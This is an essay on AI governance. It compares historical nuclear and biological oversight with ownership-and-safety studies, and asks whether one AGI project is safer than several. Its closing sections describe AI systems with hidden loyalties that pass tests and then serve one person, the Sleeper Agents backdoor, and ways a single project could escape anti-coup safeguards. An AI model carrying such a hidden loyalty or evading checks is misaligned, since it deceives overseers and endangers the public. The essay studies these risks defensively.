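In January 1956 a group of electricity companies applied to build a fast breeder reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders make more fuel than they use, and engineers had little experience with them. The Atomic Energy Commission's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public.

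The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, then told Congress that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency was still deciding whether to allow construction. The commission refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the experts' report. On 2 August the commissioners approved a conditional permit by three votes to one. One of the majority admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before settling the safety questions, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

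In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant flow and part of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The AEC could point out that its conditions had given engineers time to improve the design, and that the plant contained the accident. Even so, the AEC had clearly lowered its usual standard because it wanted the project to succeed. The companies had little need to capture the AEC, because Congress had told it to help them.

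### The liability cap

In the 1950s, nuclear companies also couldn't buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. Private insurers offered at most $60 million for each reactor, which was more than any other American industry could get but far less than a bad accident might cost. A General Electric executive told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government helped.

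Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, promising $500 million of public money on top of the private insurance and capping total liability for an accident at $560 million. Walker and Wellock note that the $500 million was a fairly arbitrary figure. Senator Clinton Anderson, who sponsored the law, didn't want to promise the industry unlimited public money. The worst accident in an Atomic Energy Commission study that year was estimated to cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The liability cap was 8% of that damage.

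The law helped victims, because a guaranteed fund is worth more than the right to sue a bankrupt company. Companies still had a good reason to avoid accidents, since an accident could destroy an expensive reactor. But the cap wrote Shavell's judgment-proof problem into law, since companies would pay nothing for damage to others beyond $560 million. Advocates of competition hope that liability and insurance premiums will slow down dangerous AI projects. Insurers did signal that nuclear power was risky, but Congress overrode that signal because it wanted the technology.

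The act also gave the safety panel permanent legal status, made its reports public and required hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three reforms but accepted them to get the insurance. Congressional staff also considered splitting the agency but advised against it because good people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. Barnard and colleagues had said much the same about recruiting inspectors.

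### Fallout and experiments on people

The AEC's weapons work put it in an even worse position to protect the public. From 1951 it tested bombs in Nevada, and the wind carried radioactive dust across the country. Scientists disagreed about the danger of small doses, so the agency could honestly say that nobody was certain. But in a 1957 booklet, it told people living near the test site, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

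Much of the harm came from radioactive iodine, which settled on pastures, got into cows' milk and collected in children's thyroid glands. Researchers at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that the Nevada tests would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, though the number could be from 11,000 to 212,000. The AEC had warned makers of photographic film in advance about fallout, which could fog their products, but it did not warn people who drank milk.

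The AEC also continued experiments on people that the Manhattan Project had begun. Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them what it was, and gave the last injection after the AEC had taken over. In an April 1947 memo, an official told staff to release nothing about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. The agency later helped to pay for studies in which researchers fed radioactive calcium to boys at a state institution in Massachusetts and irradiated the testicles of prisoners in Oregon and Washington. Most of the public learned of these experiments only in the 1990s, when President Clinton appointed a committee to investigate.

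Private institutions took part in some of this, so public ownership was not the only cause. Secrecy mattered more than ownership. Congress had let the AEC classify information to keep it from the Soviet Union, but officials also used that power to avoid embarrassment. Officials running a secret government project to build AGI would have the same power, and they would be tempted to use it to hide a test that went badly.

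### The break-up of the AEC

In the late 1960s electricity companies began ordering reactors much larger than any in operation. The US Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about half between 1965 and 1970, while its caseload grew about sevenfold. The commission's experts realised that if the fuel in a large reactor melted, the building around it might not contain the radiation. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at full scale.

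In tests on a small model in 1970 and 1971, about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the simulated fuel. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the tests didn't prove that the systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results quiet, and even withheld them from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It was seeking support for a new breeder reactor at the time, and had already moved money from safety research to the breeder programme.

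By 1974 the AEC's critics had won. That October, President Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC and gave its work to two new agencies. Both opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor licensing, while the other agency took over research and weapons and later became part of the Department of Energy.

The split removed the obvious conflict, but the habits of the staff, many of whom came from the AEC, took longer to change. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found traces of the old promotional outlook in the new regulator. Still, a purely regulatory agency recruited competent people, which is some evidence against the fear that only organizations that build the technology can attract them.

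Several proposals for AI would combine these jobs again. Sanders's fund would profit from the largest companies and vote on their safety. A government project would build the technology, use it for defence and decide how much testing it needed. If the AEC is any guide, safety will get lower priority than the other jobs unless a separate body with its own powers is in charge of it.

### Recombinant DNA

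Biologists have a better record of stopping early. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg put off the experiment.

Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that worried the group most, including giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

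About 150 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to their guess at its danger. Riskier work would need a more secure laboratory and a weakened strain of bacteria that could not survive outside it. They ruled out a few experiments. They left biological warfare off the agenda. On the last evening, several lawyers warned them that anyone who caused an accident could face ruinous lawsuits, which seems to have helped persuade the doubters.

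The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but companies received no grants, so for them the guidelines were voluntary. Genentech, which would make human insulin in bacteria two years later, had opened that April. Congress debated more than a dozen bills to cover everyone, but many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. But the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, wrote the guidelines into local law in 1977 and applied them to companies too.

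Competition between labs soon strained the guidelines. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to copy the insulin gene and used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public heard about the incident only months later, from a journalist.

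By then the danger was beginning to look smaller. Experts concluded in 1977 that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not turn into an epidemic germ. In a later experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA infected mice less easily than the virus itself did. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Some biologists came to regret the whole affair, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

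People often cite Asilomar as a model for AI, and it does show that researchers can stop before anyone has been hurt. But the full pause lasted only about seven months, and the participants lost little except time. They also had a selfish reason to be careful, because they hoped to keep politicians from writing the rules for them. Since the danger turned out to be slight, we don't know whether they would have held back for decades if it had been serious.

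The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it controlled research funding. AI developers get their funding from investors and customers, who mostly want them to go faster. In March 2023 thousands of people, including Bengio, signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but none of the leading developers did.

### Soviet biological weapons

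Governments can also promise to stop and then carry on in secret. The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned such weapons completely. The treaty had no inspectors and relied on the kind of pledge that Barnard and colleagues had thought worthless for the atomic bomb.

The Soviet Union then expanded its biological weapons programme into the largest in history. Much of it operated under the name Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian makers of drugs and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases. According to Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, staff believed that the Americans were cheating too. The military wanted the weapons, and the scientists got more money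 and better equipment than other Soviet biologists. Hardly anyone involved had a reason to object, and anyone who did so would have been in danger.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust pipe, and the next shift started the machinery without replacing it. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police took away the hospital records.

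Even the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, an expert on these weapons, found the cover story plausible in the 1980s. He changed his mind after he and his colleagues visited the city in the early 1990s and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip stretching about four kilometres downwind from the plant. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

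Private companies also make fatal mistakes, and some lie about them. But they usually can't confiscate a hospital's records or stop foreign scientists from entering the country. The Soviet state was an extreme case. An elected government with a free press would find such a lie harder to sustain, though the AEC kept its plutonium injections secret for decades.

A government that secretly trained an AI model would be even harder to catch by Meselson's method, because doctors can examine the bodies of people killed by anthrax, but an escaped model might leave only some strange network traffic.

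### Two freezers and a forgotten box

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century, and the last natural case was in 1977. A year later the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked on the floor above. Dozens of laboratories held samples at the time. The World Health Organization persuaded them to destroy or hand over their stocks, and by 1984 only two authorised stores remained, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow.

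The last known stocks of smallpox virus, held in the United States and Russia, are about as close as the world has come to restricting a dangerous thing to a few chosen institutions. WHO teams inspect both stores, and neither is known to have leaked the virus. That is a success, though it helps that the owners have no commercial reason to take the samples out. Both governments have resisted calls to destroy the stocks. They say they need them for research on drugs and vaccines, and neither can be sure the other would destroy everything.

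The official stores held only what countries had declared. Alibek says the Soviet Union was producing smallpox by the ton as a weapon at another site while it looked after its authorised samples. In 1994 Russia moved the official collection from Moscow to Vector, a Siberian institute that had worked on viral weapons for Biopreparat. Vector may have been the most secure place available, but the international system had little choice about whom to trust because it had to work with whichever states already had the virus.

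Honest owners can also lose track of what they have. In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold room near Washington found old vials, including six from the 1950s that were labeled as smallpox. Two of the six still contained live virus. The United States was supposed to have gathered its smallpox stocks in Atlanta more than thirty years earlier. The laboratory had moved from one federal agency to another in 1972, and the new agency apparently never made a full inventory.

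Controlling the smallpox samples matters less than it used to, because scientists published the virus's genome in the 1990s. In 2017, a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a close relative, from pieces of DNA ordered by mail for about $100,000. A skilled group might be able to make smallpox in much the same way, so governments now have to watch the companies that sell DNA as well as the two freezers that hold the samples.

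### What is different about AI

The American government paid for the first atomic bombs and owned them from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that frontier AI, by contrast, was developed by private companies, which still own it. The 1946 law mostly moved property from the army to a civilian agency. To do the same for AI, the government would have to take over businesses worth trillions of dollars or persuade their owners to cooperate. Nuclear power was also only a hope in 1946, so few people lost anything when the government restricted it, whereas restrictions on AI would affect more than a billion people who already use it.

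AI is easier to oversee in some ways because private companies developed it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people without the public finding out what it was for, whereas AI companies advertise their models, and researchers can test them. But a government that took over the companies might end that openness.

AI is also far easier to copy than a bomb. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and inspectors can check for theft by weighing the stock and comparing it with the records. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Pathogens are a closer comparison, because anyone with one live vial can grow more. The forgotten box of 2014 is therefore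 a useful warning for a developer that keeps copies of its weights on many machines.

The closest thing AI has to uranium is the advanced chip. By one measure, chips are even easier to control. Belfield counts 6 to 59 companies for each kind of equipment that nuclear exporters restrict, and many steps in chipmaking depend on fewer. Large data centres also use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. An authority could therefore borrow the "red light" from 1946 and treat any very large cluster of chips outside its control as a violation, whatever the owner planned to do with it.

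But controlling chips restricts training a new model much more than using a stolen one, which takes far fewer chips. The 1946 plan also relied on uranium being scarce, but by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that, as Summerscales notes, controlling the mines was no longer workable. Similarly, if better algorithms reduced the number of chips needed, an authority would have to keep lowering the size of cluster it controlled, until it was supervising machines that ordinary businesses own.

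## Whether ownership predicts safety

The Atomic Energy Commission and Biopreparat are poor tests of public ownership, because both were also secret and served the military. In more ordinary industries, researchers have compared thousands of sites that do the same work under the same law but have different owners. None of these industries is much like frontier AI, but the comparisons help show when an owner's motives affect safety.

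### Public and private polluters

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared how well public and private owners obeyed two American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of the utilities. They adjusted for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

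Public owners did somewhat worse on every measure. Their power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely to break air pollution rules in a given year, and about 20% more likely to be serious violators. Their water utilities committed about 14% more health violations, such as letting a contaminant exceed its limit, and 29% more violations of the rules on testing and reporting. Violations were fairly rare, so these gaps are small in absolute terms. The difference in health violations comes to one extra a year for every 50 utilities.

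Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital than a private one for breaking air pollution rules. They seemed slightly less likely to take formal action against public water utilities than private ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro attribute both results to politics. A company that needs a new filter can usually pass the cost on to its customers, while the manager of a public plant has to ask politicians for the money. Punishing a public plant is also awkward, because the public that the regulator serves ends up paying the fine. Closing the plant is rarely realistic either. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy, for example. Public bodies also have allies in the legislature. After the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned power company that Lilienthal once ran, lost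 in court over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, Congress exempted the dam from the law.

The study has some weaknesses. Public bodies often have to serve places that no company wants to serve, which may make the rules harder for them to meet. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air comparison to all kinds of large polluters, the difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant. They also measured how often rules were broken rather than how many people were harmed.

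Other research mostly agrees, at least on water. *National trends in drinking water quality violations* (Allaire, Wu and Lall, 2018) followed 17,900 American water systems from 1982 to 2015 and also found that private ones complied better. An earlier study by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results fit their own. Davies and Probst, in *Regulating Government*, report that public bodies are more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Water Act. They add that the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, many inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission, are the country's worst hazardous waste problem.

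This is bad news for a government AI project that relies on another part of the government to keep it safe. But in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky says that privatisation is "not the only solution", and that public agencies could also get stronger incentives and more help.

### Reactors sold into a competitive market

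Around 2000, electricity companies sold almost half of America's 103 commercial reactors to independent power producers. Most of the sellers were already private, so the sales mainly changed how the owners made money. The old owners charged regulated prices and could usually recover their costs from customers. The new owners sold electricity at the market price, and some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

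Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a difference-in-differences method to compare the change in safety at reactors that companies sold with the change over the same years at reactors that kept their owners. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' radiation doses. Safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. In a summary for general readers, she wrote slightly more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

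She thinks managers in a competitive market have a good reason to avoid incidents. At $40 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt reactor that stops loses almost $1 million in sales a day. But the same loss gives the operator a reason to keep running when it ought to stop. In late 2001, the owner of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio persuaded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to let it run several weeks past the agency's preferred inspection date. When workers inspected the reactor, they found that acid had eaten almost all the way through its steel lid.

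No American reactor had a catastrophic accident in this period, so Hausman could only measure smaller failures. Reactors with fewer unplanned shutdowns may be less likely to melt down, but nobody can check that from the data. The two worst accidents in the industry's history don't show which kind of owner is safer either, since the Soviet state owned Chernobyl and a private company owned Fukushima.

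The economist Heyes notes that the Price-Anderson Act relieved individual operators of much of the liability for damage outside the plant. The reactors therefore became less prone to failures that were expensive for their owners. This improvement is weaker evidence about dangers that fall mostly on other people.

The incentive may also weaken when a plant stops making money, because an owner has less reason to spend money on a plant it expects to shut. Hausman warned that the fleet was ageing and that some plants might have trouble staying profitable. Kewaunee in Wisconsin, one of the reactors that had been sold, closed in 2013 because it could not compete.

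### Nursing homes

*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes*, a 2009 systematic review by Vikram Comondore and colleagues, covers 82 studies of the years 1965 to 2003, most of them American. Every statistically significant difference favoured non-profit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three, while the remaining studies were less consistent. In the pooled results, non-profit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores. Non-profit homes also seemed to use fewer physical restraints and to have fewer failings at government inspections, but chance could explain those differences.

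Most of these studies compared the homes as they were, so for-profit homes might have looked worse because they took sicker or poorer residents. In *Effect of nursing home ownership on the quality of post-acute care*, David Grabowski and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by using how far patients lived from a non-profit home. People tend to choose a home nearby, and that distance probably has little to do with how ill they are. Patients who went to a non-profit home because it was closer were less likely to return to hospital within 30 days and recovered more of their mobility.

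*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) used a similar method to study private equity firms, which have an unusually strong profit motive. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually aim to sell them within three to seven years. Using the records of 4.2 million Medicare patients on short stays, the study compared 1,674 American nursing homes that private equity firms had bought in 128 deals with other for-profit homes. Going to a private equity home raised a patient's chance of dying during the stay or the next 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11%. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this amounted to about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

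A simpler before-and-after comparison showed an increase of only 2%. Gupta and colleagues think this understates the harm, because the homes took healthier patients after a takeover. But the 11% estimate depends on the distance method, and strictly applies only to patients who choose a home because it is close. Private equity firms also chose which homes to buy, and tended to pick large ones with low ratings. However, Gupta and colleagues found no sign that deaths were already rising before the takeovers, and they kept the 11% estimate in the version that a finance journal published in 2024.

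After the takeovers, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient, and interest payments more than tripled. In one of the largest deals, the Carlyle Group bought the HCR ManorCare chain in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion, and the chain had to rent them back. ManorCare filed for bankruptcy in 2018.

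Some studies of private equity homes are more favourable. Gupta and colleagues cite a study of five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of a decline in quality, though it didn't look at deaths. They also cite research showing that private equity homes did as well as others, or better, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another study found that takeovers increased staffing where homes faced strong competition and reduced it where they didn't. I would treat the 11% as the best available estimate for the patients it covers, not as a general law about private equity.

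### When the owner matters

In other industries, private equity has improved safety, so the same kind of owner can evidently help or harm it. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found that injury rates fell after private equity firms bought listed American companies. *The Operational Consequences of Private Equity Buyouts* (Bernstein and Sheen, 2016) found that restaurants did better in health inspections after a private equity takeover.

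In *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny suggested that a private contractor tries harder than a public manager to find better methods and cut costs, because it keeps what it saves. This is good unless the cuts damage something the contract doesn't specify. Their main example was prisons, where a contractor can save money by hiring cheaper, less experienced guards.

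How much harm the cuts do seems to depend on who notices them and who pays:

| Owner | Can customers judge safety? | Can a regulator punish the owner? | Does an ordinary failure cost the owner much? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Partly | Yes | Yes, if customers stay away |
| Nursing home | Poorly | To some extent | Rarely |
| Private water company | Rarely | Yes, up to a point | Rarely |
| Public water utility | Rarely | Only weakly | Rarely |
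| Reactor in a competitive market | No | Yes, by closing it | Yes, through lost sales |

Customers are a weak check on nursing homes even when they have information, whereas a restaurant with dirty tables loses business without an inspector's help. The US government gives each nursing home a star rating, but patients hardly respond to it, and the government pays about three quarters of the average home's bills.

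Private owners aren't always easy to punish. Thames Water is a private monopoly that serves about 16 million people in and around London. In 2025 the regulator fined it £123 million, mostly over its handling of sewage, but let it put off most of the payment because it was close to collapse. Konisky and Teodoro's argument about public plants applies here too, since the water supply had to continue.

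Reactor operators have another reason to be careful, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident, they set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. AI developers might come to see a disaster at a rival as a threat to themselves too, though they could also gain the rival's customers.

By these standards, frontier AI looks more like nursing homes than reactors, because customers can't see most safety failures and developers wouldn't pay for most of the damage. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reported growing interest in strict liability for developers, but warned that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI.

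The US government can already hurt a developer's sales, as its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic showed. If it could also suspend a model after a near miss, developers would have a reason to prevent small failures, much as reactor operators do. The nursing home studies suggest that without such a penalty, the owner's motives matter a good deal. That favours owners who gain less from skimping on safety, but it is not a general argument for public ownership, because a government project would be the hardest developer to punish.

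The private equity results are also a reason to look at both a developer's charter and its financial obligations. Anthropic has to meet its spending commitments however long a safety test takes, though those commitments aren't the same as a nursing home's debts.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison of AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes it twice a year. For the July 2026 edition its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades in each of six areas, and averaged those to get an overall score from 0 to 4.3:

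| Company | Legal form | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of an ordinary company | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Ordinary company | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Ordinary company | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Ordinary company | D− | 0.87 |
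| xAI | Ordinary company, but a benefit corporation until May 2024 | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Ordinary company | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Ordinary company | F | 0.33 |

The two mission-bound companies came first and second, with an average score of 2.47, compared with 0.93 for the other seven. If the ranking were random, those two would take the top two places one time in 36.

Part of this is circular, because a company's legal form is one of the 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute also listed Anthropic's public benefit status among its strengths in the summer 2025 edition. But this explains little of the gap. Without governance, the letter grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, and the order of the other companies hardly changes.

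Legal form is much harder to separate from the people who chose it. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic worried about AI risk, and might have hired safety researchers and published safety policies under any structure. DeepMind's founders had similar worries, and their laboratory scores nearly as well as OpenAI although it belongs to an ordinary company. The institute rated the quality of each company's whistleblower protection policies, giving Anthropic 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4.

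The index also measures openness more than safety, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The institute acknowledges that it relies mostly on what companies disclose, that it can't verify their claims, and that it couldn't assess what they spend on protecting their model weights. Ten of the indicators concern information sharing. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

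Legal form made no obvious difference to whether companies kept their safety commitments when caution became a disadvantage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. Two of the four are mission-bound. None of the nine companies reviewed got better than a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks.

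### Too few developers

Konisky and Teodoro had about 49,000 yearly records from power plants and hospitals, and needed them to detect a difference of about one percentage point. Nobody will have anything like that many for frontier AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an ordinary developer had a 10% chance of a serious accident each year and a mission-bound one had a 5% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 430 yearly records from each kind of developer, which two mission-bound companies would take more than two centuries to produce.

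The index doesn't cover government projects, public laboratories or joint international projects, because none of them builds frontier models. Evidence about them has to come from other industries, where researchers have mostly measured routine failures.

We could learn more by following a single company through a change in ownership or structure, as Hausman did with reactors that changed owners. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI's grade fell from D in the previous edition to F in July. OpenAI finished its restructuring in October 2025, and its grade fell from C+ to C. But between the editions, the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents, and xAI stopped answering the survey, so ownership may not explain either drop.

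## Whether one project is safer than several

Choosing a trusted developer usually means having fewer developers. A government that backs one project has to stop the others or absorb them, because otherwise it has only added a competitor. Fewer developers could slow the race, but it would also give more power to whoever remained.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues say they think it is very unclear whether merging Western AGI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power.

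### Racing at home and with China

A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat, so its managers would have less reason to cut precautions. Hadshar and colleagues suspect the difference would be modest. Governments could instead restrain separate companies by law, and teams inside the project might still race each other. The Atomic Energy Commission had a monopoly on American nuclear weapons, yet in 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos competition. Merging Western companies' projects would also end any competition between them to be safer.

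Merging Western AI projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. Putting all the West's AI chips into one project might speed it up and lengthen the American lead. The longer lead would let the project slow down later, when AI was passing human ability and safety work mattered most. But China might merge its own developers in response, and might do it faster. If merging gained the United States six months and China's response gained China eight, the American lead would shrink by two months. Bureaucracy could slow the Western project, and so could China, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its companies to beat China would also find a pause hard to defend politically, however long its lead.

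China has plenty of developers it could merge. Five released major models within about a month in early 2026, according to the think tank CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Z.ai trained one of these, GLM-5, entirely on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. This suggests that cutting off American chips would not stop China from competing. It doesn't show that China could match a merged Western project, because following the leading developers takes far fewer resources than leading.

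Hadshar and colleagues are also unsure whether merging projects would reduce theft. A single project might guard its model weights better, but spies would try harder to steal them, so merging might do more to stop criminals than to stop China.

### Power, and what would change the verdict

With its rivals gone, a single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and few outsiders would have both the skill and a reason to expose its misconduct. The public would probably get advanced AI later and pay more for it, because a monopoly can hold back its best model without the risk of losing customers to a rival. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president can involve himself much more deeply in one AI project than in six.

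Careful design could reduce these problems. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and colleagues doubt that such limits would last. Competing companies have to serve customers to survive, whereas a monopoly would serve them only because its rules required it to, and a project with enough power might ignore those rules.

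They would reconsider their verdict if any of these turned out to be true:

- Only a single project can protect its models well enough.
- Governments can't regulate the race between separate Western companies.
- China would speed up less than the West did, perhaps for lack of chips, so merging would lengthen the American lead.
- Somebody finds a dependable way to make a single project share its AI and to stop its leaders from staging a coup.
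- AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end the world, is a much greater danger than tyranny. Hadshar and colleagues put the risk from misaligned AI below 10%.
- Politicians could set up a good single project but would regulate separate companies badly.
- A merger is coming anyway, so people should try to get a good one soon.

The doubt about regulation looks stronger now than in 2024, because the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and, as Gan pointed out, sets no limit on speed. Many safety researchers, though, care most about how AI takeover compares with tyranny. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone by default would accept a considerable risk of tyranny to prevent that. But this supports merging projects only if merging makes AI takeover less likely, which depends largely on how China would respond.

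Hadshar and colleagues argue that high training costs lead to few projects but not necessarily to one, although people who think a merger is inevitable often point to those costs. If AGI would earn $300 billion and each project cost $100 billion, three projects could split the market and still break even. But a leader whose AI improved itself might pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer mattered. To prevent this, Hadshar and colleagues suggest making the leader sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. That would limit the leader's power, but it would also give more people access to capable models.

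They conclude that the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. Some of their designs fall between one project and several. For example, a central project could do only pretraining and safety testing, and share models slightly behind its best with companies that adapt and sell them.

One project could also become dominant without a merger. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first developer of AGI soon developed superintelligence and nobody restrained it in time. The project's board would decide whose orders the AI obeyed. The AI might run nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country, so the board would in effect govern the world.

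In that case Forethought would prefer a coalition of democracies to a company, whose AI would probably answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders. Each member of the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes, because a country might otherwise gain votes by creating digital citizens. But a company is also the developer least likely to become dominant, since its government could take it over first. This argument concerns who should run a dominant project, and gives little reason to create one.

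### How AI could make a coup easier

Attempts to seize power can fail because too many people refuse to take part. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take over in Moscow, but members of the elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within three hours.

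In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI much more capable than today's could remove the need for human cooperation in a coup. A head of state could insist that the AI systems that replaced soldiers, police and officials obey him alone. He wouldn't need to replace a whole army, since small forces have carried out coups when other units stayed in their barracks.

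An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty. It would appear to serve its army or agency and pass every test, then act for one person at a critical moment. A developer's chief executive could order the loyalty built in, or an engineer or foreign spy could add it without the company's knowledge. Evan Hubinger and colleagues built something similar on a small scale in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues add that AI will increasingly build later AI, so a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to its successors.

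Finally, a few executives or officials might have the best AI to themselves. They could set millions of copies to work on hacking, propaganda, new weapons and political strategy, while their opponents had only weaker systems. This method would need less cooperation from outsiders than the others, which work only after armies and agencies have handed important jobs to AI. But the advantage depends on how far the best model is ahead of the next best. A lead of a few months may not be enough today, but it could be if AI research suddenly became much faster.

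### Which safeguards a single project could drop

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for developers and governments. A single project could get out of most of them:

| Safeguard | How a single project could escape it |
|---|---|
| Models refuse to help anyone seize power | Its leaders retrain the models or keep an unrestricted copy |
| Independent experts check models for hidden loyalties | It classifies the work, and few experts work anywhere else |
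| Security rules bind even the most senior staff | Those staff appoint the people who enforce the rules |
| Several independent groups have access to the best AI | It withdraws their access, and they have no other supplier |
| The armed forces buy AI from several developers | There is only one developer to buy from |
| No single person commands enough military AI for a coup | The head of state ignores the law, and the AI obeys |

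A company can abandon safeguards too, but its rivals may notice and expose it. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise governments to avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to build safeguards against coups into any such project from the start.

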